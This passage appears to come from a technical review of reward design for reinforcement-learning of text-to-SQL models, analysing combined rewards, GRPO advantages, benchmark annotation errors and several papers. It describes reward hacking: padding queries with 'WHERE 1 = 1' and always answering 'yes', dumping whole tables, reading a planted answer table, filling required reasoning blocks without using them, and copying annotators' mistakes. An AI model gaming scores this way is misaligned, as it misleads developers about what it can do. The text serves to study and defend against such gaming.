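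HERO's final instructions tell the model to use the fewest joins that give a correct query, and to use `DISTINCT` only if the question asks for distinct values. A speed score would favor the same choices, but these instructions came from optimizing accuracy under a comparator that ignores repeated rows. Adding VES to that process would strengthen the incentive to leave out `DISTINCT`, and BIRD's comparator would still not detect wrongly repeated rows in the final output.

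Evidence of gaming is clearer for database engines, the software that runs queries, than for generated queries. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) reports that AI agents building an engine called GenDB-V hard-coded where TPC-H's data generator places certain rows. This inflates the engine's speed but doesn't make its answers wrong, because GenDB-V checks its assumptions and falls back on slower code if they fail.

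## Scores that combine several terms

Developers often want more from a model than a correct result, such as queries that run, use the right tables and follow the hints supplied with the question. A combined reward scores the result and each of these other goals separately, then merges the scores. If the merging is careless, a model can make up for a wrong result with points from the other terms, called side terms.

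### Four ways to combine terms

- A **weighted sum** multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- A **gate** counts a side term only if another condition is met, usually a correct result.
- A **cap** limits how much a wrong query can earn.
- A **constraint** has no fixed weight. The developer sets a target, such as 95% of queries running without errors, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight until the model meets it.

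Suppose a developer adds bigram overlap to EX with a weight of 2. In the shop example, the near-copy with the wrong year has an overlap of 0.69, and the correct query with a table alias has 0.14.

| Method | Near-copy (wrong) | Table alias (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: EX + 2 × overlap | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Gate: overlap counts only if EX is 1 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Cap: wrong queries earn at most 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.29 |

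At a minimum, a combined reward should never score a wrong query above a correct one. The weighted sum fails this test. Any weight below 1.82 would put these two queries in the right order, but to be sure about every query, the developer has to compare the highest-scoring wrong query possible with the lowest-scoring correct one.

### Reasoning-SQL's six terms

Pourreza and colleagues say they chose the weights in Reasoning-SQL so that the reward would pass this test. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms, each between 0 and 1 before weighting. The last two columns show the highest reward a wrong query can get and the lowest a correct one can get.

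| Term | Weight | Best wrong query | Worst correct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Score from a model judge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Runs without errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same tables and columns as the reference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bigram overlap | 1 | just under 1 | 0 |
| Output format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | just under 6 | 6 |

The reward passes only because the training code automatically gives every correct query full judge credit. The judge reviews only queries that return the wrong result, so without that credit a correct query could score as little as 4. The judge's prompt specifies a score from 0 to 2, but the published pseudo-code is written for a score from 0 to 1. If a developer multiplied a score on the 0-to-2 scale by the weight of 2, a wrong query could earn almost 8.

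A result that matches by chance counts as correct here, so the shop query with the dropped filter gets full credit for execution and for the judge's verdict. It also resembles the reference query, which brings its total to 8.39. The correct query with the alias gets 8.14. EX alone would score the two equally, but the other terms rank the wrong query higher.

The model under training could also raise the judge's score for a wrong query by following style rules. The judge's prompt lists twelve rules, some of them about style, such as preferring joins to nested queries and never concatenating text in the output. The model's own prompt contains almost the same list.

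Pourreza and colleagues don't report any such behavior, and accuracy on BIRD's development set rose slightly with each added term:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 58.73 |
| Execution match | 62.32 |
| + runs without errors | 62.84 |
| + tables and columns | 63.10 |
| + bigram overlap | 63.75 |
| + model judge | 64.01 |

The four side terms together added 1.7 points. The judge accounts for about four questions of that gain, too few to distinguish from noise. Pourreza and colleagues noticed that the model improved on the formatting terms first and on the task later, which suggests that it earned the easiest rewards first.

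### Why small weights can have large effects

Passing the ordering test is not enough under GRPO. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct result, 0.05 for correct formatting and 0.05 for a query that runs. The table shows three groups of four rollouts.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, side terms ten times smaller | 0.010, 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
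| First rollout correct | 1.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | +1.73, −0.50, −0.61, −0.61 |

In the first group, the rollouts differ only in their side terms. GRPO scales that difference up, as it does with timing noise, so making the side terms smaller doesn't change the advantages. In the third group, the correct rollout accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so the same difference of 0.05 produces a gap of only 0.11 between advantages, compared with 2 in the first group.

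Side terms therefore steer training on exactly the questions the model cannot solve. The ordering test does not prevent this, because the group has no correct query to score highest. CodeGemma learned to dump tables from a reward that passed the test by 1,000 points.

If the side terms reward formatting, the model learns formatting from the hardest questions instead of learning to answer them. Gating the side terms, so that only correct answers earn them, fixes this when every rollout in a group fails. The problem remains when every rollout succeeds, because the bonus is then the only difference between their rewards.

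Another remedy is to leave out the division. The algorithm printed in Pourreza and colleagues' paper only subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages in the first group would be only ±0.025. But their side terms are large. If the judge gave the near-copy full marks and the dump none, the two wrong queries would score 5.69 and 2.33, a gap of 3.36 points, which is more than the 3 points for execution match.

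### The AgentTune exploit

Rai and colleagues found a flaw in the SQL reward of AgentTune, a toolkit for training language models that use tools. It affected yes/no questions. A model could pad its query with `WHERE 1 = 1`, a condition that is true for every row and so filters nothing, and then answer "yes" regardless of the data. They compared this trick with honest SQL, meaning the reference queries, on 360 questions:

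| Questions | Honest SQL | Padding and always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 314 with the answer "yes" | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 46 with the answer "no" | 3.10 | −2.00 |
| All 360 | 3.10 | 2.45 |

The trick never outscored honest SQL, so the reward technically passes the ordering test. A tie is still a problem, because padding is easier than writing a correct query. If a failed honest attempt also scores −2.00, honest SQL earns a higher average reward than the trick only when the model answers more than 87% of the questions correctly, because 87% of the questions have the answer "yes". If half the answers were "yes", the trick would average 0.55 and the threshold would be 50%.

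The maintainers merged a fix from Rai and colleagues that lowered the trick's score to 2.20. AgentTune also has an optional term that checks the query's result. With that term turned on, the trick scores 1.20 and honest SQL scores 5.10. The optional term helps far more than the fix, but developers have to know to turn it on.

The fix also repaired a second bug, which had made the reward code treat every tool result as "no rows". Each term in a combined reward adds more code that can fail this way, and the total may still look plausible when it does. Rai and colleagues constructed the exploit themselves, so it is evidence that a shortcut exists, but not that a model learned to use it.

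### Designs meant to resist gaming

Three other systems pass the ordering test with room to spare. These scores are for rollouts in the required format:

| System | Best wrong query | Worst correct query | What still separates wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRUST-SQL* | 0.3 | 1.1 | Whether the query runs |
| DualSQL | 0.1 | 0.8 | Extreme length |
| ReViSQL | 0 | 0.6 | Whether the reasoning contains certain blocks |

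#### TRUST-SQL's schema reward

In *TRUST-SQL*, the model starts without seeing the database's schema. It explores the database, proposes a list of the tables and columns it needs, writes a query and confirms it. A schema reward compares the proposed list with the tables and columns in the reference query. The paper tested several versions on BIRD with a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Schema reward | Accuracy | Average turns |
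|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | – |
| Added to the final reward | 58.7 | – |
| Separate, exact match, not gated | 52.7 | 6.71 |
| Separate, exact match, gated | 64.5 | 5.64 |
| Separate, graded, gated | 64.0 | 5.03 |

Removing the gate lowered the score by 11.8 points, to below what the model scored with no schema reward. The paper attributes this to the ungated reward encouraging redundant exploration. Choosing between an exact match and graded credit changed the score by only 0.5 points, which could be noise.

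"Separate" means that each rollout gets two advantages. One comes from the schema reward and applies only to the text up to the proposal. The other comes from the final reward and applies to the whole rollout. The system multiplies the schema advantage by 0.25 after dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight keeps its effect even when every rollout gets the same final reward. This avoids the problem with small weights in ordinary GRPO.

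Even with a gate, too large a weight can lower accuracy. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered accuracy to 54.2%, as the model kept exploring for more and more turns. Some of that drop may be due to general instability, because training also broke down with a limit of 12 turns instead of 10.

The paper reports one case of what it calls reward hacking. Its usual recipe first trains the model on example solutions. Without that step, the model learned to read every table and column in its first turn and finish in about four actions. It scored 59.9% on BIRD, compared with 64.9% for the full recipe. The paper calls this result "largely illusory", which seems too harsh, since the queries still had to return the right results. The model skipped selective exploration, which the designers wanted but the reward did not require. That habit would become a problem on a database too large to read in full.

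The gated reward may create a new shortcut. The scorer uses the model's latest proposal, so a model could write and test a query first, then propose the columns it used and collect the schema reward without any planning. The exact-match requirement also withholds the reward from correct queries whose columns differ from the annotator's, and such queries are common on BIRD.

#### DualSQL's floor, bonus and cutoff

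In DualSQL, one model first picks the relevant columns and then writes the query. For the query, Chen and colleagues use this reward:

$$R = \max(R_{\text{task}},\ 0.1F) - P$$

*R*<sub>task</sub> is 0 for a wrong query, 1 for a correct one, and 1.1 for a correct one if the model also used a database tool. *F* is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. *P* is a penalty of up to 0.2 for outputs longer than about 28,000 tokens, and the total cannot fall below 0.

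The format credit sets a minimum reward, so it adds nothing to the score of a correct query. If every rollout in a group is wrong but properly formatted, each one normally earns 0.1 and the model learns nothing from the group. But a wrong answer of 30,000 tokens earns 0, so training slightly favors stopping sooner on questions the model can't solve.

Chen and colleagues added the tool bonus to stop the model from answering without consulting the database. Because the bonus is gated, a wrong query doesn't receive it, but a model can collect it with a single pointless call such as `SELECT 1`. Like ReViSQL's penalty of 0.2, the bonus can have a stronger effect than its size suggests. If only one of 16 correct rollouts used no tool, training discourages that one as strongly as if it were wrong. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 1.76 tool calls for each query it writes. At least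 some of those calls are useful, since removing the tool that runs queries lowers the model's accuracy.

The format rules require each turn to contain some reasoning and either a valid tool call or a final answer, and they forbid repeating an identical call. The system stops a rollout as soon as it breaks a rule. Chen and colleagues explain that otherwise the model would learn that format errors are acceptable as long as the final answer is right. Training also ignores the turns before a format error, so the model isn't penalized for sound reasoning in them.

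Accuracy kept improving during training with these safeguards but eventually collapsed without them. Chen and colleagues switched them all off together, so it is unclear which ones mattered. The rules check only form, so a model could satisfy them by writing one word of reasoning per turn, or by changing a space in a repeated call.

The reward for picking columns has a larger loophole. An exact selection earns 1. A selection that includes everything necessary plus extras earns 0.9 if at least a fifth of it is necessary, and at least 0.7 otherwise. A selection with the right tables that misses one necessary column earns at most 0.7. Returning the entire schema therefore scores at least as well as a careful selection that omits one necessary column.

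The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole. On average, 93.1% of the columns and tables it selected were in the reference query, and its selection was complete for only 65.8% of questions. It could have received a higher reward by adding columns in uncertain cases.

#### ConstrainedSQL's changing weights

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, let the training algorithm set the weights. The main reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Five constraints must each hold for at least 95% of responses:

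- The response has the right format.
- The query runs.
- The response exceeds a minimum length.
- The final answer makes up between 25% and 75% of the response.
- The query makes up a large enough share of the final answer.

Each constraint *i* has a weight *λ*<sub>i</sub>, and training repeats three steps:

1. Score each rollout by adding the weights of the constraints it meets to its main reward.
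2. Update the model with GRPO.
3. Measure the share of responses *c*<sub>i</sub> that meet each constraint, and adjust its weight:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(c_i - 0.95)\big)$$

Here *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If only 80% of queries run, the weight on running rises by 0.15*η*. If 99% run, it falls by 0.04*η*, and it can fall to 0. This reduces the reward for something the model already does reliably, which a fixed weight would not do.

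At any moment, though, the model is training on a weighted sum, and the formula puts no upper limit on the weights. If they add up to more than 1, a wrong response that meets every constraint can outscore a correct one that meets none. On a question where every rollout fails, any weight above 0 can still produce full-sized advantages.

The constraints also don't depend on what the query means. A model can satisfy all five by writing the right amount of filler and then a long, irrelevant query that runs. Because the targets are averages, a model could also break a constraint on every question of one difficult type and still meet them, as long as those questions make up less than 5% of the total.

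Chen and colleagues prove that solving the problem with adjustable weights comes close to the best constrained solution if the model is flexible enough. The proof takes the reward as given, so it does not protect against lucky matches.

They compared their method with SQL-R1, a system whose developers designed a combined reward by hand. The table shows their own rerun of SQL-R1:

| Model size | Test | SQL-R1 | ConstrainedSQL |
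|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Spider | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| 3 billion | BIRD | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| 7 billion | Spider | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| 7 billion | BIRD | 60.9 | 61.9 |

The SQL-R1 paper reports higher figures for the larger model, including 63.1 on BIRD, which would put that model ahead on BIRD. Chen and colleagues give reward hacking as a reason for their design, but they don't measure it in either system. They also don't train a model using the same terms with fixed weights, so the gains can't be credited to the changing weights alone.

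#### ReViSQL's required blocks

A model can lose accuracy by ignoring BIRD's hints. One hint defines sodium-free recipes as those with a sodium value of 0, but a model trained by Zhu and colleagues counted every recipe with a value below 5. They read 33 of that model's failures and attributed 8 to ignored hints.

They responded by requiring two blocks of text in the model's reasoning. By its second turn, the model must restate each hint as a requirement for the query. Just before its final answer, it must verify that the query meets each requirement. A missing block incurs a 0.1 penalty, in addition to the deduction for queries that VeriEQL rejects. After training with these penalties, only 1 of 23 failures came from an ignored hint.

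The counts are small, and part of the improvement may come from the new prompt, which was introduced with the penalties and asks for the blocks. When Zhu and colleagues later examined 64 failures of their final system on two corrected versions of a BIRD test set, they still found ignored hints, but in only three of the failures.

The obvious new shortcut is to fill in the blocks without using them, since the scorer only checks that the text is there. A model could write that its query respects the definition of sodium-free, filter on values below 5 anyway, and avoid the penalty. A query that fails to match still earns at most 0. But on questions the model can't solve, the blocks may be the only reason one rollout scores higher than another. If 4 of 16 wrong rollouts lack one block, GRPO gives those four an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the model learns to fill in the blocks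 even though its queries are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues judged the failures by reading the queries, so empty blocks alone can't explain the fall from 8 to 1. A more direct check would be to change a hint, for instance by redefining sodium-free as below 5, and see whether the query changes too.

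## What models learn in training from a flawed score

Much of the evidence so far shows that a shortcut exists, either by calculation or because researchers wrote queries that use it. Whether a model learns the shortcut depends on training. Three conditions matter most:

1. The model must already write the shortcut at least occasionally.
2. The shortcut must earn more, on average, than the model's honest attempts at the same questions.
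3. Rollouts in the same group must earn different rewards, because otherwise GRPO learns nothing from the group.

A shortcut that only ties with honest attempts, as a lucky match does with a correct query, gets no push from the reward itself.

### Shortcuts the model already writes

GRPO can only reinforce what the model produces. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which makes this dependence explicit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats it as well established that the ideal result of such training is an "exponential tilt" of the starting model:

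$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the starting model writes query *y*, *π*\*(*y*) is the probability after ideal training, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward. If a lucky match and the correct query both get a reward of 1, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

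Few queries have a probability of exactly zero, so a model may find a shortcut in a long training run that it did not find in a short experiment. Rai and colleagues' training runs each produced 1,440 rollouts. If a model writes a certain hard-coded answer once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 13% chance of writing it at least once in a run of that length. A run of 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, produces about 307,000 rollouts, and the same answer would appear about 31 times.

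*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested how earlier habits affect later training, using a task other than SQL. Small models first learned from example solutions, some of which cheated, and then went through reinforcement learning with a score they could raise by cheating. When 5% of the examples cheated, most of the models started cheating during reinforcement learning, and they started sooner when the share was larger. *Wrong the Same Way* cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which about 1% was enough.

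CodeGemma learned to dump tables while SQLCoder, trained with the same reward, did not. This might also be because CodeGemma wrote such queries more often before training, but that is only a guess, since Kulkarni and Srikumar don't report how often either model did so.

### The planted answer sheet

Rai and colleagues tried to cause reward hacking by adding a table called `saved_reports` to every database. The table contained the original database's reference answers to half of its questions. The hidden copies had the same table with the same answers, so a model that read it could earn full reward on the original database but would fail on any copy where the correct answer had changed.

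At first, the model read the table in none of 360 rollouts, so GRPO had no table reads to reinforce. Rai and colleagues then rewrote 35 of the 353 example solutions to read the table and trained the model on those before reinforcement learning. The next table shows how reinforcement learning affected this behavior, with one run per reward.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Single-database reward | Hidden copies |
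|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers that read the planted table | 16.9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Test answers that were correct | 8.1% | 15.4% | 12.9% |

Cheating nearly disappeared under both rewards, including the single-database reward, which cheating could exploit. During training, 39 of the 60 rollouts that read the answer table received that reward, an average of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for other rollouts. Cheating probably failed so often because the table held answers to only half of the questions.

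About a tenth of the example solutions here cheated. Half that share was enough for cheating to grow in *Countdown-Code*, but it did not grow here, which suggests that a cheating habit grows only if it also earns more reward than the alternative.

The averages don't show differences between questions, though. GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so training could reinforce cheating on a hard question even if cheating scores poorly overall. In a group of six with one successful cheat and five failed honest attempts, the cheat has an advantage of +2.24, the highest possible for a group of that size. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that a more informative test would plant a trick on questions the model cannot solve.

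### Training with and without hidden copies

Rai and colleagues trained the same model twice, changing only the reward, to isolate the effect of a flawed score. They used Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it first on example solutions and then with 60 steps of GRPO on questions about their synthetic shops.

One version used a match on the original database as its reward. In the other, a query that matched on the original earned a reward equal to the share of hidden copies on which it also matched. A query that matched on the original and one of two copies earned 0.5. This rule is milder than the all-or-nothing rule from the audit.

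They repeated the comparison with three seeds, which change the order of the questions and the random choices in training. For the shop questions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched on the original database and four new copies. For Spider, an answer had to pass Zhong and colleagues' test suite.

| Seed | Shop questions, single database | Shop questions, hidden copies | Spider gain from hidden copies |
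|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | +1.6 |

The stricter reward did worse on the shop questions and slightly better on Spider, where accuracy was 29.3% against 27.8%. Neither difference is reliable, because both reverse with seed 1. Intervals that allow for variation between seeds run from 13.7 points worse to 7.3 points better on the shop questions, and from 3.2 points worse to 6.4 points better on Spider.

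If Rai and colleagues had run only seed 2, they could have reported that hidden copies lowered the score by seven points. An interval that accounted only for the choice of test questions would have made that result look reliable. Most reward comparisons in text-to-SQL papers rely on a single run each, which is a good reason to distrust small differences in them.

The experiment was unlikely to find a difference because the two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of rollouts. Between 84% and 88% of rollouts matched on the original database, and few of those matches were due to luck. Only 202 of the 893 hidden copies used in training exposed a known mistake that the original database did not.

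Most groups also had no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. In one run with hidden copies, only 28 of the 240 groups contained rollouts with different rewards, and the single-database reward would have produced differences in 26. If all the questions had been equally hard, about 60% of groups would have had mixed results, so the model must have answered many questions successfully almost every time and others almost never.

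Lucky matches became rarer under the flawed reward. With seed 0, their share of rollouts fell from 10.4% to 7.5% when the reward used one database, and from 13.3% to 5.8% when it used hidden copies. This is probably because a mistake that goes unnoticed on one question changes the result on another, so even a weak score discourages such mistakes on balance.

The study provides little evidence about stronger models. Cohere's much larger Command A got 81.0% of the shop questions right when prompted once without tools. The test was also unusually hard for the small model, because 214 of the 331 questions involved outdated records, which no training question covered.

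### Hard questions

Rai and colleagues got a different result when they trained on 36 hard questions. Before reinforcement learning, 89% of the model's matches on these questions were lucky. The researchers again compared the two rewards, this time giving credit only to queries that matched on every hidden copy.

| Share of rollouts that were lucky matches | First 10 steps | Last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
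| Single-database reward | 58.8% | 72.9% |
| Hidden copies | 52.9% | 53.3% |

All three conditions held here. The model often wrote wrong queries that matched by luck, those queries received higher rewards than its other wrong attempts, and some groups contained both. The growth did not appear in the second run, where lucky matches received no reward. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a text-to-SQL model learning wrong queries because they were rewarded. But there was only one run per reward, and the wrong queries were ordinary mistakes rather than elaborate tricks.

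The stricter reward kept lucky matches from becoming more common but did not teach the model to answer correctly. The model got 9.4% of the shop test right before reinforcement learning, 7.1% after training with the single-database reward, and 6.3% after training with hidden copies. GRPO still needs some correct queries to reinforce, even when the reward withholds credit from lucky matches.

### What Reward Blindness proves

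Nair and colleagues give a formula for how well a reward can distinguish queries with a certain error from queries without it. They call it Reward Error Sensitivity:

$$S(R, e) = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid e] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no } e] \,\big|$$

The two terms are the average rewards of queries with and without error *e*. If queries that omit a status filter receive an average reward of 0.4 and all others receive 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.3.

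When *S* is zero, queries with and without the error have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't specifically push the model toward or away from the error (the Reward Blindness theorem). A second result is that the error's frequency falls in proportion to *S* and the number of training steps when the steps are small and the error is unrelated to anything else in the reward.

In Nair and colleagues' simulation, with EX as the reward, join errors stayed at their starting rate of 20% if they never changed the result. Nair and colleagues also tested a reward that adds credit for avoiding errors, as judged by error detectors. The next table compares the rewards when 30% of join errors changed the result.

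| Reward | Join errors after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| EX | 5.4% |
| EX plus perfect error detectors | 2.1% |
| EX plus unreliable error detectors | 3.3% |

So EX can remove an error that is only sometimes visible, but it takes longer. This may have happened to the lucky matches in Rai and colleagues' main runs. By contrast, the false positive rate in Zhu and colleagues' training run stayed near 32.8%. One possible explanation, based on the theorem, is that mistakes that never affect the result persisted.

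The formula ignores the sign of the difference, which matters for reward hacking because a reward that favors the error also gets a high sensitivity. On Rai and colleagues' hard questions, lucky matches earned 1 and most other wrong queries earned 0, so the sensitivity was high. According to the second result, lucky matches should then have become rarer, but they became more common. Keeping the sign would fix this flaw.

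An average over many questions can also hide what a model learns about each one. Suppose that on one question an error always fails and honest attempts succeed, while on another the error always matches and honest attempts fail. The averages for the error and for honest attempts are equal, and *S* is zero. GRPO would still teach the model to avoid the error on the first question and to make it on the second.

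The simulation uses no language model, and Nair and colleagues made its two error rates independent. It therefore confirms their algebra but cannot show whether errors in real queries are independent enough for the theorem to be useful.

Their estimates for real rewards are weaker still. They took published error counts for four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which uses reinforcement learning. For EX, they estimated the sensitivity as

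$$\hat{S}_{\mathrm{EX}} = |a - (1 - \pi)|$$

where *π* is the share of queries flagged by an error detector that really are wrong, and *a* is the accuracy of the unflagged queries. For their own proposed reward, which uses those detectors, they set the sensitivity to about *π*.

This favours Nair and colleagues' reward by construction. If the detector is reasonably good, the first formula equals *π* minus the error rate of the unflagged queries, so its value is below *π* unless those queries are all correct. With *π* at 0.87 and *a* at 0.6, EX gets 0.47 and their reward gets 0.87, although nobody has measured how that reward treats real queries. In the simulated version, a join error that leaves the result unchanged lowers the reward by only 0.25 points, so the sensitivity to such errors must be well below 0.87. Nair and colleagues leave training a language model with their reward to future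 work.

### When the reference query is wrong

A model can earn reward through a lucky match or a hard-coded answer, but the correct query would also earn it. If the reference query is wrong, the correct query usually earns nothing, and the model can get full reward only by returning the same wrong result as the reference.

One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers, so it searches near a point in northern Ukraine.

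*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD's small development set (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). An earlier paper by the same team, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, found errors in 80 Spider questions, a slightly higher rate of 66.1%.

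An AI reviewer flagged most of the errors, and human experts confirmed them. The most common cause was an annotator misunderstanding the data or the schema. The rates also include ambiguous questions, so they overstate how many reference queries are plainly wrong.

To see how the errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and scored 16 systems on both versions. Accuracy changed by between −7% and +31% relative to the original score, and 12 systems improved. Some moved up or down by nine places:

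| System | Original rank | Rank after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. That estimate comes from 16 systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Jin and colleagues also rewrote some of the questions, so the new ranking partly reflects how well each system handles clearer wording.

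One missing keyword explains much of the change in the gap between CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL. In five of the 100 questions, the annotators wrote `COUNT` where they needed `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)`. CHESS used `DISTINCT` and was marked wrong on all five. OpenSearch-SQL made the annotators' mistake on four of them and was marked right. In Jin and colleagues' earlier paper, OpenSearch-SQL led CHESS by 71% to 62% on the original questions. Fixing only those four would have cut its lead to one point.

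#### Learning the annotators' mistakes

In training, a wrong reference query easily meets all three conditions. A model is likely to repeat the annotator's mistake sometimes, because people and models tend to leave out the same things. The mistake earns 1 and the correct query earns 0, so rewards differ within the group. If 14 of 16 rollouts are correct and two repeat the mistake, each wrong query gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. A lucky match would only earn the same reward as the correct query.

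In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took 600 BIRD training questions, corrected the 372 that had errors, and trained five models on each version. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original questions were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

The study also tested a training algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels, which did not consistently help. The algorithm assumes that errors occur at random and at a known rate, but annotators' mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

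A related experiment in mathematics shows that training can easily reinforce mistakes a model already makes. Zhu and Kang trained a model on wrong answers it had produced earlier. Compared with training on correct answers, the model earned 149% more reward, because it could easily reproduce its old mistakes, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 9% lower.

Using random numbers as the answers did even more harm, leaving the model worse than it was before training. A model could hardly learn to guess random numbers, so a bad reward can damage a model without teaching it a shortcut.

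#### Is that gaming?

It is usually misleading to say that a model is gaming the score when it repeats an annotator's mistake. Repeating the mistake does fit a literal definition of a shortcut, since the model scores well without answering the question correctly. It would also count as reward hacking if training makes the mistake more common.

A model games a score when it takes a shortcut even though a correct answer would also have earned full marks. But when the reference query is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, and training rewards the model for reproducing the mistake. Testing on hidden copies of the database exposes hard-coded answers but not copied mistakes, because the reference query makes the same mistake on every copy, so someone has to correct the reference itself.

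The exception would be a model that can work out the correct query but submits the one it expects the annotator to have written. This is gaming, since the model uses its knowledge of the scoring to replace a correct answer it could have given. A developer can't distinguish this from an honest mistake by scores alone, but could look for it by checking whether the model uses `DISTINCT` in its exploratory queries and then drops it from its final answer.

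None of this applies to OpenSearch-SQL, which prompts an existing model and was not trained on BIRD's score. Its four wrong answers are scoring errors. It may have picked up the annotators' habits, but from the BIRD examples in its prompts rather than from a reward.

### Cleaner data and better rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of fixing the reference queries and fixing the reward. For their ReViSQL system, experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and found errors in 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the hints. Overall, 61.1% of the examples had at least one error.

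A second expert checked the corrections and rejected 16.2% of those from the first round, and some questions went through four rounds. A program also sent a correction back if the new reference query returned the same result as the old one. Most of the 52.1% are therefore errors that changed the expected result, so a correct answer would have failed against about half of the reference queries.

Zhu and colleagues then trained Kimi-K2.6 with and without each change. The reward changes were the 0.2 penalty for queries that VeriEQL rejects and the 0.1 penalties for failing to restate and check the hints. The table shows accuracy on 498 BIRD questions, first with only the reference queries corrected and then with the questions and hints corrected too. Some figures are calculated from the differences they report.

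| Training | Corrected references | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| Original data, changed reward | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Corrected data, ordinary reward | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Corrected data, changed reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Training on the original data made the model worse, even though that dataset has 3.8 times as many questions as the corrected one. In the first column, the model trained on corrected data answered 36 more questions correctly than the untrained model. Changing the reward as well raised accuracy from 88.55% to 91.37%, or another 14 questions.

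Correcting the data therefore contributed about two and a half times as much as changing the reward. The gap is much larger if the baseline is training on the original data instead of no training. With the changed reward in both runs, correcting the data raised the score by 85 questions.

The second gain is still substantial, at about a quarter of the remaining errors. But each figure comes from one training run, and the two kinds of penalty were always switched on or off together, so the gain can't be credited to catching lucky matches alone.

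The comparison also had no run with the original data and the ordinary reward, so it is unclear whether the changed reward helps when many references are wrong. It could do harm when a correct query happens to return the same result as a wrong reference. VeriEQL may then find a database on which the two differ and cut the correct query's reward to 0.8, while a query that repeats the annotator's mistake would keep its full reward of 1.

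The same group helped correct both the training questions and the test questions, so the model may have learned the group's own conventions. Results on Spider 2.0 make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another model, Qwen3-235B, trained with the ordinary reward, scored 11.8 points higher on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 with corrected BIRD data than with the original, and 14.0 points higher on Spider 2.0-Snow.

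Thinking Machines reports that the full ReViSQL system scores 92.97% on the questions with corrected references when it generates 16 queries and returns the most common result. The human score is 92.96%, but it comes from BIRD's own test set, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Many of the remaining failures are disagreements about what a question means. Zhu and colleagues examined 64 of them and attributed 44 to ambiguity. One question asks about "Fresno schools", which could mean schools in the city or the county. The reference query uses the county, and the model used the city. Further training on such questions could raise the score by teaching the model which reading the annotators prefer, without improving its SQL.
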